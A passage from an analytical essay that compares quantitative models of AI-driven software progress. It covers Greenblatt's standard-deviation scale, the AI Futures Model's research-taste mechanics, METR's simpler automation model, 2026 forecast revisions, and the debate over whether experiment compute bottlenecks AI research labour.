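The first term is the synchronisation time, and the second is the time the chips take to read the model's weights. Erdil's simple model gives a maximum of 234 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, on 26 H100s. For GPT-4, the maximum is 56 tokens a second on 173 H100s, based on an outside estimate of its design. Cerebras chips are faster, but a company in a purely software-driven explosion has to use the chips it already owns.

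Better software can still raise the limit. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* reports that a model's maximum speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so a model with a third as many parameters could run about 1.7 times as fast. If much of the software gain comes from making models smaller, 1.25 times per OOM is therefore a cautious estimate. *LLMs can be faster* also lists algorithmic ways to reduce delays, such as cutting wasteful reasoning and stopping a calculation early when the answer is clear.

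### Measuring ability beyond the best human

An AI's rank in a profession has an obvious meaning until the AI is the best in that profession. Beyond that point, Greenblatt, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, compares it with the best person from several imagined Earths. An AI ranked ten times higher than the best person on our Earth is as good as the best person from ten Earths.

His other scale uses standard deviations (SDs) within a profession and assumes that ability follows a normal distribution. Each OOM adds about 1.2 SDs. In a profession of two million people, someone 3 SDs above the median ranks about 2,700th, and someone 4 SDs above ranks about 63rd. Someone at 5 SDs would be slightly better than the best in the profession, or about the best from two Earths. The best person from about 500 Earths would be at 6 SDs, and the best from 400,000 Earths would be at 7 SDs.

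The starting AI is about half an SD below the best human in AI research. The scales then diverge quickly:

| OOMs gained | Ability on the rank scale | Ability on the SD scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tenth-best person | 0.5 SDs below the best person |
| 1 | Best of 2 Earths | 0.7 SDs above |
| 2 | Best of 40 Earths | 1.9 SDs above |
| 3 | Best of 800 Earths | 3.1 SDs above |
| 6 | Best of 6.4 million Earths | 6.7 SDs above |

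In a normal distribution, each additional SD above the mean reduces the fraction of people above that level by a larger factor. If an AI already equals the best person in a profession of two million, gaining another 1.2 SDs raises its rank roughly 900-fold, compared with 20-fold on the rank scale. After x OOMs, the fraction of people better than the AI falls as 10^(−ax) on the rank scale, but roughly as 10^(−(ax)²) on the SD scale, where a is a constant.

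Greenblatt prefers SDs overall because he thinks the rank scale underestimates how fast AI improves beyond the human range. In the board game Go, for example, he estimates that the best program one could train today with 10^25 operations would be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. On the rank scale, 3 OOMs would make it only the best of about 8,000 Earths, and it would need almost 7 OOMs to be the best of a billion. This is reasonable evidence against the rank scale, but it isn't decisive, because at the high end of his range the rank scale also puts the program past the best of a billion Earths. He thinks rank may be more accurate near the level of top humans, where AI has improved more slowly than the SD scale implies.

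Neither scale describes people who could exist. In fields other than AI research, where the AI starts about 1 SD below the best person, six OOMs would take it to about 11 SDs above the median. Greenblatt guesses that physical limits on the brain cap human variation at 7 to 9 SDs. Under a normal distribution, it would take more than 10^21 Earths to produce one person at 11 SDs. Beyond the human range, an SD is just a unit for extrapolating whatever makes some people more able than others.

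Greater ability is the largest of the three factors on Greenblatt's preferred scale, but on the rank scale it matters less than the extra copies. In Davidson's illustration, each SD of research ability makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Six OOMs add 7.2 SDs on Greenblatt's scale, which would make progress about 19 times as fast. On the rank scale, they add only about 3 SDs, which would make progress 3.4 times as fast. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, 729 times as many copies make progress about 7 times as fast, and faster thinking about doubles the rate of progress.

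How the gain is split among copies, speed and ability also affects whether progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is that a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of copies, so a tenfold gain should be worth 100 times as many copies. Greenblatt's extra copies and speed are together worth 3.75 times as many, so the ability gain would have to be worth about another 27 times to reach 100. But if one standard deviation of ability is worth three times as many researchers, as in Davidson's illustration, Greenblatt's gain of 1.2 standard deviations is worth less than four times as many. The whole gain is then worth about 14 times as many copies, or only 1.15 doublings of copies per doubling of training efficiency. That is close to the lower exchange rate that would reduce Davidson and Houlden's r to about 0.7, which is too low for progress to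 accelerate.

### Where 1.2 standard deviations comes from

Greenblatt starts by comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people also take, converting each model's percentile into standard deviations. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, for an average of 1.2. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude.

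OpenAI's reasoning models give a similar figure. At competitive programming and on a mathematics contest, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large. But he counts only the compute for reinforcement learning. A reader pointed out that if o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the earlier models would have used far less for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, so total compute would have only about doubled from o1-preview to o3. The same 2 SDs would then imply more than 6 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning probably produced most of the improvement on these tasks, so ignoring pre-training made his estimate only slightly too low.

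Brain size gives a much higher estimate. An SD of brain volume is about 12% and is associated with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase is about 20 successive increases of 12%, so if brain volume corresponds to training compute, an OOM adds 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs. If volume corresponds to model size instead, a tenfold larger brain is like a model that also needs ten times as much data, and so a hundred times as much training compute. That is two OOMs, so the estimate falls to 3 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt also considers that the number of connections may grow faster than volume. He gives 5 SDs for his middle case, but the same calculation gives about 4.

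The correlation between brain size and IQ may partly reflect other causes. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and harmful mutations may do the same. The estimate also extrapolates from a weak correlation among ordinary people to a brain ten times normal size. Greenblatt gives the estimate little weight, but it still raises his best guess.

Greenblatt gets another high estimate from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. He counts this as about 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, which implies more than 4 SDs per OOM. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and other versions seem to have crossed the human range more slowly. The program also searches through possible moves before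 each turn, and he thinks the figure might be closer to 1 without that search.

These sources disagree partly because they count different things as compute, and partly because exams, IQ tests and Go test different abilities, none of which is research ability. One reader used a virology benchmark, which is closer to professional work and gives models' percentiles among human experts. Between GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 and o3 in April 2025, models improved on it by about 0.9 SDs a year. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, that is about 0.8 SDs per OOM.

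Greenblatt later explained why his estimate is above most of the evidence from language models. He expects returns to be higher once AI is good enough to automate research, and he thinks the comparison of o1 and o3 gives a low estimate because OpenAI did not scale up pre-training at the same time. But he said he would be sympathetic to a lower number. At 0.8 SDs per OOM, six OOMs would leave the AI about 4 SDs above the best AI researcher. At 3 SDs per OOM, they would leave it more than 17 SDs above.

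The Redwood Research essay also checks the result without using compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about 3 SDs. Five more years of progress at that rate would add 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from the main method. But AI would probably already be speeding up research during that period. If AI closed the gap in one calendar year, with progress at three times the normal pace, that would amount to three years of ordinary progress, and five more years of ordinary progress would add only 5 SDs. A company could measure this rate shortly before full automation, so it would be a better basis for a forecast than exams or brains.

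### Putting everything into ability

Greenblatt later clarified that he meant gains from better algorithms, and that adding hardware would work differently. Many algorithmic discoveries make a model cheaper or faster to run without making it more capable, so a company would take part of each gain as extra copies even though ability is so valuable. If it cared only about ability, it would have to throw those discoveries away. Greenblatt guessed that aiming only at ability would raise the gain from 1.2 SDs per OOM to perhaps 1.3 or 1.4.

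Over six OOMs, the company would gain an extra 0.6 to 1.2 SDs but give up a factor of 729 in copies and almost four in speed. If an SD is worth as much as tripling the number of researchers, this is a very bad trade. Smaller models are also quicker to train, which the company needs in order to fit several generations into a year, and they suit work that benefits more from many workers than from brilliant ones.

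Developers of commercial models have taken gains in more than one form. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Claude Opus 5 came close to the performance of Claude Fable 5 at half the price per token. Anthropic later priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below Fable 5.1.

### Spending more computation on each problem

Greenblatt's split mostly leaves out methods that make AI more capable by using much more computation each time it runs, though he acknowledged that they could change the trade-offs a great deal. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a hundredfold increase in the computation spent on each task. That would shrink Greenblatt's starting workforce from 20,000 copies to 200, or slow all 20,000 to half human speed.

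In return, the copies would be better. Ord reports that using ten times as much computation per task can match the performance gain from 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Suppose a company uses all of Greenblatt's 3.75-fold gain in labour from one OOM of software progress for longer reasoning. If pre-training compute is worth as much as effective compute in general, this adds 0.3 to 0.7 SDs to the 1.2 it already has. The total of 1.5 to 1.9 SDs is higher than Greenblatt's estimate for aiming only at ability. The company couldn't continue this for long, because gains from longer reasoning often level off after a few OOMs, and six OOMs of software progress would increase labour almost 2,800-fold.

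The exchange also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* found that the range over which a developer can efficiently swap training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, grows with scale for some techniques and shrinks for others. Ord expects extra computation to help most when a problem needs many steps or its answer is easy to check. Coding fits this description better than choosing a research direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that he expected larger gains from better scaffolding on very large tasks than he had before.

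Evidence from AI research itself suggests that the returns fall quickly. *Expenditure horizon* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares how much AI agents and people can improve a program for the same money. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time, and estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. Agents did better than people on small budgets, but after more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated that people became the better value at between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

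METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running it again mostly produces improvements it has already found. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress at any budget, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 H100s, which they used wastefully.

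## The AI Futures Model: research taste as the main driver

Greenblatt's estimate treats research ability as a single quantity. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, separates coding from research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues built the model partly because they consider the number of parallel workers, which Davidson and Houlden use as their unit, much less natural than the quality of research taste.

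The model simulates a leading AI company from the 2010s onwards, through the automation of coding and then of research. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff and get as much done as they would without AI. This milestone is easier to reach than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to match a staff 30 times as large and 30 times as fast. The later milestones are the familiar ones, from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

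### From coding labour to better software

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked through the model with its makers and wrote out its equations. The main steps are:

1. **Coding labour.** The model adds up the coding that people and AI do, then raises the total to a power of about 0.5. A hundred times as much coding labour therefore counts as ten times as much.
2. **Experiment throughput.** It combines coding labour with experiment compute to find how many experiments the company can run. Compute has diminishing returns too, with an exponent of 0.65.
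3. **Research effort.** It multiplies throughput by research taste. If taste doubles, the same experiments yield twice as much.
4. **Software.** Research effort improves software according to the growth law, dS/dt = effort × S^(1−β).

Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding and improves its taste, so the loop begins again.

The second step determines how much extra coders are worth. If C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both relative to their starting values, throughput is:

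X = [a × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ at its median of −0.155, each input becomes less useful as it outgrows the other. The weight a sets the most that unlimited coding labour could achieve. Lifland told AXRP that, with taste and compute fixed, this limit is around 15 times the original speed. Setting a to match gives:

| Increase in coding labour | After the exponent of 0.5 | Increase in throughput |
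|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 2.7 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 5.2 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 15 times |

A thousandfold increase in coding labour helps no more than making research taste 2.7 times as good. Better taste increases what the company learns from each experiment, so it isn't limited by the same shortage of chips.

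The limit of 15 is very uncertain: the modellers' 90% range is 2 to 201. With the same ρ, the gain from a thousandfold increase in coding labour would be between 1.3 and 5.5 times across that range. In the median formula, a tenfold cut in experiment compute leaves 36% of the original throughput, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland had earlier assumed for AI 2027.

### Where copies and speed enter

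The model has no separate term for serial speed. A company with 30 times as many coders, each working 30 times as fast, has 900 times as much coding labour, and the exponent of 0.5 reduces this to 30. The result is labelled "serial coding labor", but 900 times as many coders at the original speed would give the same figure.

Davidson and Houlden discount only the extra copies. Doing that here would give 30^0.5 × 30, or about 164, instead of 30. But throughput would rise only from 2.7 to 3.8 times its original level, because experiment compute already limits it. Treating speed as part of coding labour therefore matters less here than in a model that gives labour more weight.

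A more important omission is any effect of numbers and speed on taste. In the model, a thousand AI researchers who spend a subjective month planning an experiment choose no better than one who spends an hour. One reader of the model suggested that faster thinkers could compare and combine many designs before running any of them, but expected the benefit to fall off sharply until new results arrived. Kokotajlo has said he wants to examine serial speed more closely, because the model simply assumes that experiment compute is the bottleneck.

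### A scale for research taste

In the model, the median human researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Because the model's distribution of taste is lognormal, each additional SD multiplies taste by the same factor. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 SDs above the median, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53, almost the same as the 1.5 in Davidson's illustration.

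AI gains a fixed number of SDs for each OOM of effective compute. Lifland's median settings imply about 1.35 SDs per OOM, slightly more than Greenblatt's 1.2. Starting from an AI with the taste of a median researcher, and leaving aside the model's upper limit on taste, this gives:

| SDs above the median researcher | Research taste | OOMs of effective compute gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
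| 3.1 (99.9th percentile) | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 45 | 6.7 |

In the model, a company's research taste is the average across its researchers, with AI replacing everyone whose taste is worse than its own. This makes the early gains small. If the median researcher's taste is set to 1, the human average is about 1.09, because a few people are far above the median. Replacing the worse half of the staff with an AI of median taste raises the average only to 1.23. Once AI matches the best researcher, the average rises to 3.7, about 3.4 times the human level.

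### Nine standard deviations

The SIAR leads the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, so this scale puts it a little over nine SDs above the median, with a taste of about 50. Kwa got the same figure by cubing 3.7, since nine SDs is roughly three times the distance from the median to the best. He said he had no idea whether a researcher at that level would have ideas 50 times as good.

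In reply, the modellers pointed to a survey of 12 people, which suggests that one SD near the top of the profession is worth about as much as the average SD from the median to the top. The median ratio was 1.01 when respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 when they had 100 in mind. This supports a constant factor per SD among human researchers, although the modellers advised taking it with "a huge grain of salt".

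The survey can't provide data on the six SDs above the best human. If Greenblatt is right about the limits of human biology, no person could ever reach a SIAR's level. Estimates of taste in this range therefore depend heavily on the extrapolation. If each SD beyond the best researcher were worth half as much on a logarithmic scale, it would multiply taste by 1.23 instead of 1.53, and an AI at nine SDs would have a taste of 13 instead of 45.

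The modellers also extrapolated how fast AI gains SDs of research taste. They looked at how fast AI moved through the human range in other domains and assumed that taste would behave similarly. Lifland told AXRP that nobody had publicly studied how taste improves as models become more capable, even though he considers this the most important input to the fastest takeoffs.

The model puts a ceiling on taste. Each SD adds less as AI approaches it, so taste grows more slowly than the constant factor implies. The modellers say that the exponential is still a good approximation around the human range and that the limits of intelligence usually have little effect on the time to ASI. The ceiling would therefore do little to correct the forecast if returns began to fall just above the best human.

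### When taste alone makes progress accelerate

The modellers use the term "taste-only singularity" for a takeoff in which research speed doubles faster and faster because of better taste alone, with no further help from coding or new chips. Whether this happens depends on two numbers:

- m is the number of OOMs that taste gains when software improves by one OOM.
- β is the number of OOMs by which the company's accumulated research must grow to improve software by one OOM.

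Lifland's median settings give an m of 0.248 and a β of 0.315. A tenfold improvement in software makes research taste about 1.8 times as good (10^0.248) but requires about 2.1 times as much accumulated research (10^0.315). Progress slows down because the required research grows faster than taste improves.

The general condition follows from the growth law. If taste is proportional to S^m and throughput is constant, research effort is also proportional to S^m, and:

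growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β. Research speed doubles when taste doubles, which requires software to improve by a factor of 2^(1/m), or about 16 at the median. During that time the growth rate of software changes by a factor of 2^((m−β)/m). The next doubling of research speed therefore takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last one. With the median values this is 1.21, so each doubling takes about 20% longer. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, m/β corresponds to an r of 0.79, compared with their 1.2, though their figure also includes gains from extra copies and faster thinking.

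Doublings get shorter in 38% of all simulations with Lifland's settings. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling takes at most 70% as long as the one before, a speed-up at least as strong as the median in the AI 2027 forecast. The modellers attribute most of the change since AI 2027 to their lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste.

Slower doublings don't rule out a fast takeoff. In the table's hypothetical case, the first doubling of research speed takes three months. Four doublings make research 16 times as fast, slightly more than the step from SAR to SIAR requires.

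| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months for each of the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (median) | 3, 3.6, 4.3, 5.2 | 16 months |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 months |
| 0.7 (AI 2027) | 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.0 | 7.6 months |
| 0.5 (the fastest possible in the model) | 3, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 | 5.6 months |

The median run takes only about twice as long as one with AI 2027's acceleration. Over such a short period, the length of the first doubling matters at least as much as whether later doublings are shorter. That length depends on how much coding automation has already sped up research and how fast software was improving beforehand.

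A taste-only singularity is much more sensitive to the value of taste above the human range. If each standard deviation of taste beyond the best researcher were worth half as much, m would fall to 0.124 and each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last. The four doublings would then take about ten years.

### How long takeoff takes

With Lifland's settings, the median simulation takes five years to go from automated coder to ASI. His own forecast is considerably faster.

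| Time from automated coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

Kokotajlo's median is 1.5 years. Lifland also has a long tail of slow takeoffs, with a 20% chance of more than about ten years.

Lifland departs from the model mainly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also expects a company with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute. The first reason is unrelated to a software intelligence explosion, so his two-year median is not a forecast for software progress on fixed hardware. The model's five-year estimate also includes growth in compute, and a company with no new chips would usually take longer.

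In the model, takeoff is slower when the automated coder arrives later, largely because compute is growing more slowly by then. Kwa changed a setting that should affect only how soon the automated coder arrives, but the time from automated coder to ASI also rose, from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers then changed a different setting to delay the automated coder to about the same date, and takeoff again took just over four years.

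Takeoff times can also be misread from forecast dates. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task were about three years apart, but his median for the time between these milestones was only 1.25 years. Both distributions have long tails, and subtracting one median date from another generally doesn't give the median time between the two events.

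### What the result depends on

The number of standard deviations of research taste that AI gains per order of magnitude has the largest influence on takeoff. Kwa found that unfavourable values of several other inputs could each stretch the time from automated coder to ASI beyond six and a half years. These inputs include the gap between median and top researchers, the automated coder's initial taste, the rate of software progress in 2024, and the two estimates that determine how much coding labour can do without more compute.

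β is somewhat better grounded. Lifland says the modellers set it by simulating AI progress since about 2012 and choosing a value that reproduces the observed trend, whereas earlier work relied more on other fields or crude estimates. But this still requires them to reconstruct how much research effort went into AI in those years, and the threshold for acceleration depends on the ratio of β to m, so a good estimate of one can't make up for a poor estimate of the other.

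Kwa also questioned how the model averages taste. If three in every 1,000 researchers have a taste of 3.7, replacing them with median researchers would lower the company's average by less than 1%. At a real company, losing those three could be a disaster because they might set the direction for everyone else. The modellers agreed that a plain average was too simple, and had planned to replace it but ran out of time. An accurate replacement would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI controls.

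Correcting this would probably reduce the effect of the SAR's arrival. If a company already gets much of the benefit of its best researchers' taste, giving everyone that taste adds less than the model's factor of 3.4. The correction would not reduce the gains from AI that surpasses the best human, which drive the fastest takeoffs.

Kwa also objected that the model applies the same exponent of 0.5 to human and AI coders, although AIs might coordinate much better. The modellers agreed that separate exponents would be better. With an exponent of 0.7, a 900-fold increase in coding labour would raise throughput 3.6 times instead of 2.7. This gain is useful but no larger than the gain from improving the AI's taste by about 0.7 SDs.

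Kwa also doubted that the formula for throughput still holds when labour is extremely abundant. The modellers based it on questions about human researchers, and superhuman researchers might find ways to run each experiment with less compute. The model could count some of this saving as better taste, since taste includes anything that increases the value of an experiment, but it has no other direct way to represent it.

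Another reader objected to the assumption that AI gains taste simply by having more effective compute. In their view, researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and it becomes less useful as the field moves to larger models and unfamiliar methods. An AI that had read every textbook would start with good taste but would need a steady supply of new results to keep it. If this is right, a shortage of experiments limits taste as well as throughput, so the two factors can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

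Another commenter used the same connection to argue for faster progress. AI coding tools let researchers run more experiments, which should help them develop taste more quickly. Both objections seem sound. Extra experiments could help taste improve faster while coding is still the bottleneck, but after that a fixed supply of chips would slow the improvement.

### A simpler model without taste

Kwa's larger complaint was that the model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 he published an alternative with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model doesn't distinguish research taste from software engineering. Kwa regards the early stages of taste as an extension of the planning that coding already involves, and he leaves the later stages out of the model.

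The simpler model divides AI research into tasks, of which AI can do a fraction f:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when f is 99%, each of these gets 100 times as much human labour as it did before automation. The fraction f rises with effective compute but never quite reaches 100%, so people are always the bottleneck.

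The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, mostly because of growth in compute. With α at about 0.21, near the middle of METR's range, a hundredfold increase in labour per task multiplies research output by only 2.6. This is close to the AI Futures Model's estimate for coding labour, although the formulas are different.

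Within its parameter ranges, METR's model can't produce accelerating software progress on fixed hardware. Near full automation, labour per task grows in proportion to S^v, where v measures how quickly better software leads to more automation. For progress to accelerate, v × α would have to exceed β. METR's highest values for v and α are about 0.67 and 0.35, so v × α is at most about 0.23, below METR's lowest value for β, 0.3.

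Leaving out taste only partly explains why progress slows down in METR's model. The two models also differ on β, which sets how quickly software improvements become harder to find. The middle of METR's range is 0.65, about twice Lifland's median. At that value, progress would slow down even if METR added a taste effect as strong as Lifland's m of 0.248.

Kwa presents his model as a forecast of when AI research will be automated, and says that superhuman taste could make the subsequent takeoff faster than the model implies. He also deliberately made several assumptions that slow progress. His results are still useful for judging the AI Futures Model because they suggest that progress could become extremely rapid by the mid-2030s without a taste-only singularity, as long as compute keeps growing. They offer much less support for a rapid takeoff without new chips.

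Kwa also criticised the AI Futures Model's use of time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes humans. The model's original version extrapolated time horizon to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. According to METR, changing the assumption about how quickly successive doublings get easier could move that date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research would narrow the range.

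### The 2026 revisions

The first revision mostly changed the starting date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

The AI Futures Project addressed the weakness of time horizon in a larger revision later in 2026. It added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It gives uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is currently 2 and would be about 20 when the automated coder arrives, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

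The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the same people guessed the inputs to all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo and Lifland also still disagree. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) observed that their forecasts were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

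In the revision, Lifland also concluded from an unpublished evaluation that AI research taste was improving faster than he had thought. He raised his estimate of the best researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 and his setting for the speed of improvement, called the taste slope, from 2.1 to 2.3. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast, chose higher values for both, and Kokotajlo kept his existing values.

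These changes look minor, but the median was already close to the threshold for acceleration. The slope seems to use a different unit from the 1.35 SDs per OOM above, but m should rise in proportion to it and to the logarithm of the best researcher's taste. Keeping β at 0.315 for everyone gives:

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Best researcher's taste | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
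|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, revised | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

On this calculation, Lifland's revision removes about two thirds of the slowdown, and the other two forecasters' medians imply a taste-only singularity. Their actual values of β may differ, so the last two rows are only a guide. The rows still show that a small disagreement about taste is enough for forecasters to expect opposite kinds of takeoff.

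Another change, by contrast, makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The original model applied software improvements immediately, whereas the revised version simulates the training run needed to put them into use. Retraining mattered less in Davidson and Houlden's model, where a company could keep shortening its training runs.

Halstead suspects that real research has other delays that the model misses. His forecast includes a 25% chance that some such delay makes AI take at least six months to go from automated coder to the level of top human experts, however good its research taste. He also allows for new chips and factories to shorten the slowest takeoffs. Both adjustments are guesses, but the first accounts for serial time, which the model's equations omit.

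## The dispute over whether experiment compute caps the gain from labour

The models described so far disagree about what happens when labour outgrows the compute available for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's model, every doubling of labour adds 41% to research input, however much labour there already is. In the AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold if compute and taste stay fixed. Economists can describe both cases with one formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

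Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is labour, all relative to their starting values.
- a is the weight of compute. At the start, 1% more compute raises the pace by about a%.
- ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often give the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

When ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), the form that Davidson and Houlden use. Each extra unit of labour helps less than the one before, but enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term, so with K at 1 the pace cannot exceed a^(1/ρ). If labour and compute have equal weights, the cap is 0.5^(1/ρ).

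| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 30 times the labour | From 900 times the labour | From unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 4.4 | 13 | 102 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 30 | No limit |

At a ρ of −0.4, 30 times as much labour gives more than half of the maximum speed-up, and 900 times as much gives 85% of it. Going from 900 to 9,000 times as much labour would raise the speed-up only from 4.8-fold to 5.3-fold. These figures do not discount for copies that duplicate each other's work. With Davidson and Houlden's discount, the arrival of ASARA speeds up progress 15-fold at a ρ of 0, but only 7.5-fold at −0.2 and 4.3-fold at −0.4.

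The cap also depends heavily on the weights. Raising compute's weight from a half to two thirds lowers the cap from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 102 to 15 when ρ is −0.15.

### The case for a strong bottleneck

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a software-only explosion is unlikely. Erdil's earlier work with colleagues had found it about as likely as not, assuming that researchers' effort is the only input. Erdil and Barnett think research also needs data from experiments. Among the kinds of software they consider, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but accept that it can't show how far labour could replace experiments.

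Erdil and Barnett use evidence from other industries to estimate the strength of the bottleneck. A 2014 study of American manufacturing estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They say this would be enough to make a software explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also point out that software libraries and coding tools have automated much of the programming in research without an explosion in results. They call all this evidence low-quality and don't rule out that AI research is an exception.

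They don't show how they get the limit of less than tenfold, but the growth law gives a similar answer. "Labour's share" is the percentage gain in research input from 1% more labour. Progress accelerates only while λ times labour's share is larger than β. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, λ is 2.4 times β, so labour's share has to stay above 42%. If it starts at 50%, it drops below 42% once labour has grown 2.3-fold with a ρ of −0.4, or 5.4-fold with a ρ of −0.2. Acceleration can therefore end long before the pace nears the cap. The result depends heavily on r, though. With an r of 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, acceleration would last until labour had grown almost 100-fold if ρ is −0.4 and about 9,000-fold if ρ is −0.2.

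Some improvements may also be impossible to recognise without large experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, distinguishes advances that help at any scale from advances that help only in large models. Josephson's team added three advances of the first kind to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, and together they helped as much as multiplying training compute by 3.5. The transformer, which the team counts as the second kind, helped as much as multiplying compute by 10 to 50 in large models. Josephson estimates that advances of the second kind account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. But the team ran its tests at only one small size, so the division into two kinds rests mostly on published work.

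Anson Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, describes experiments with training runs of several sizes. At 10^15 operations, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of language model, and at 3 × 10^16 operations it was 26 times as efficient. If the gap keeps widening in larger runs, much of the apparent progress in software came from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, and a company with fixed hardware would lose that source of progress. However, the experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, and the conclusion about modern models requires extrapolating to 10^23. The conclusion also applies less clearly to improvements in training data, which Ho thinks explain a large part of recent progress.

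### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answered Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15 and gives several reasons to expect a value closer to 0 in AI research.

Studies of ordinary industry usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers faster or more capable. In estimates over longer periods, labour tends to replace capital more easily, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around the input they have most of. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI could reorganise its research in days or weeks.

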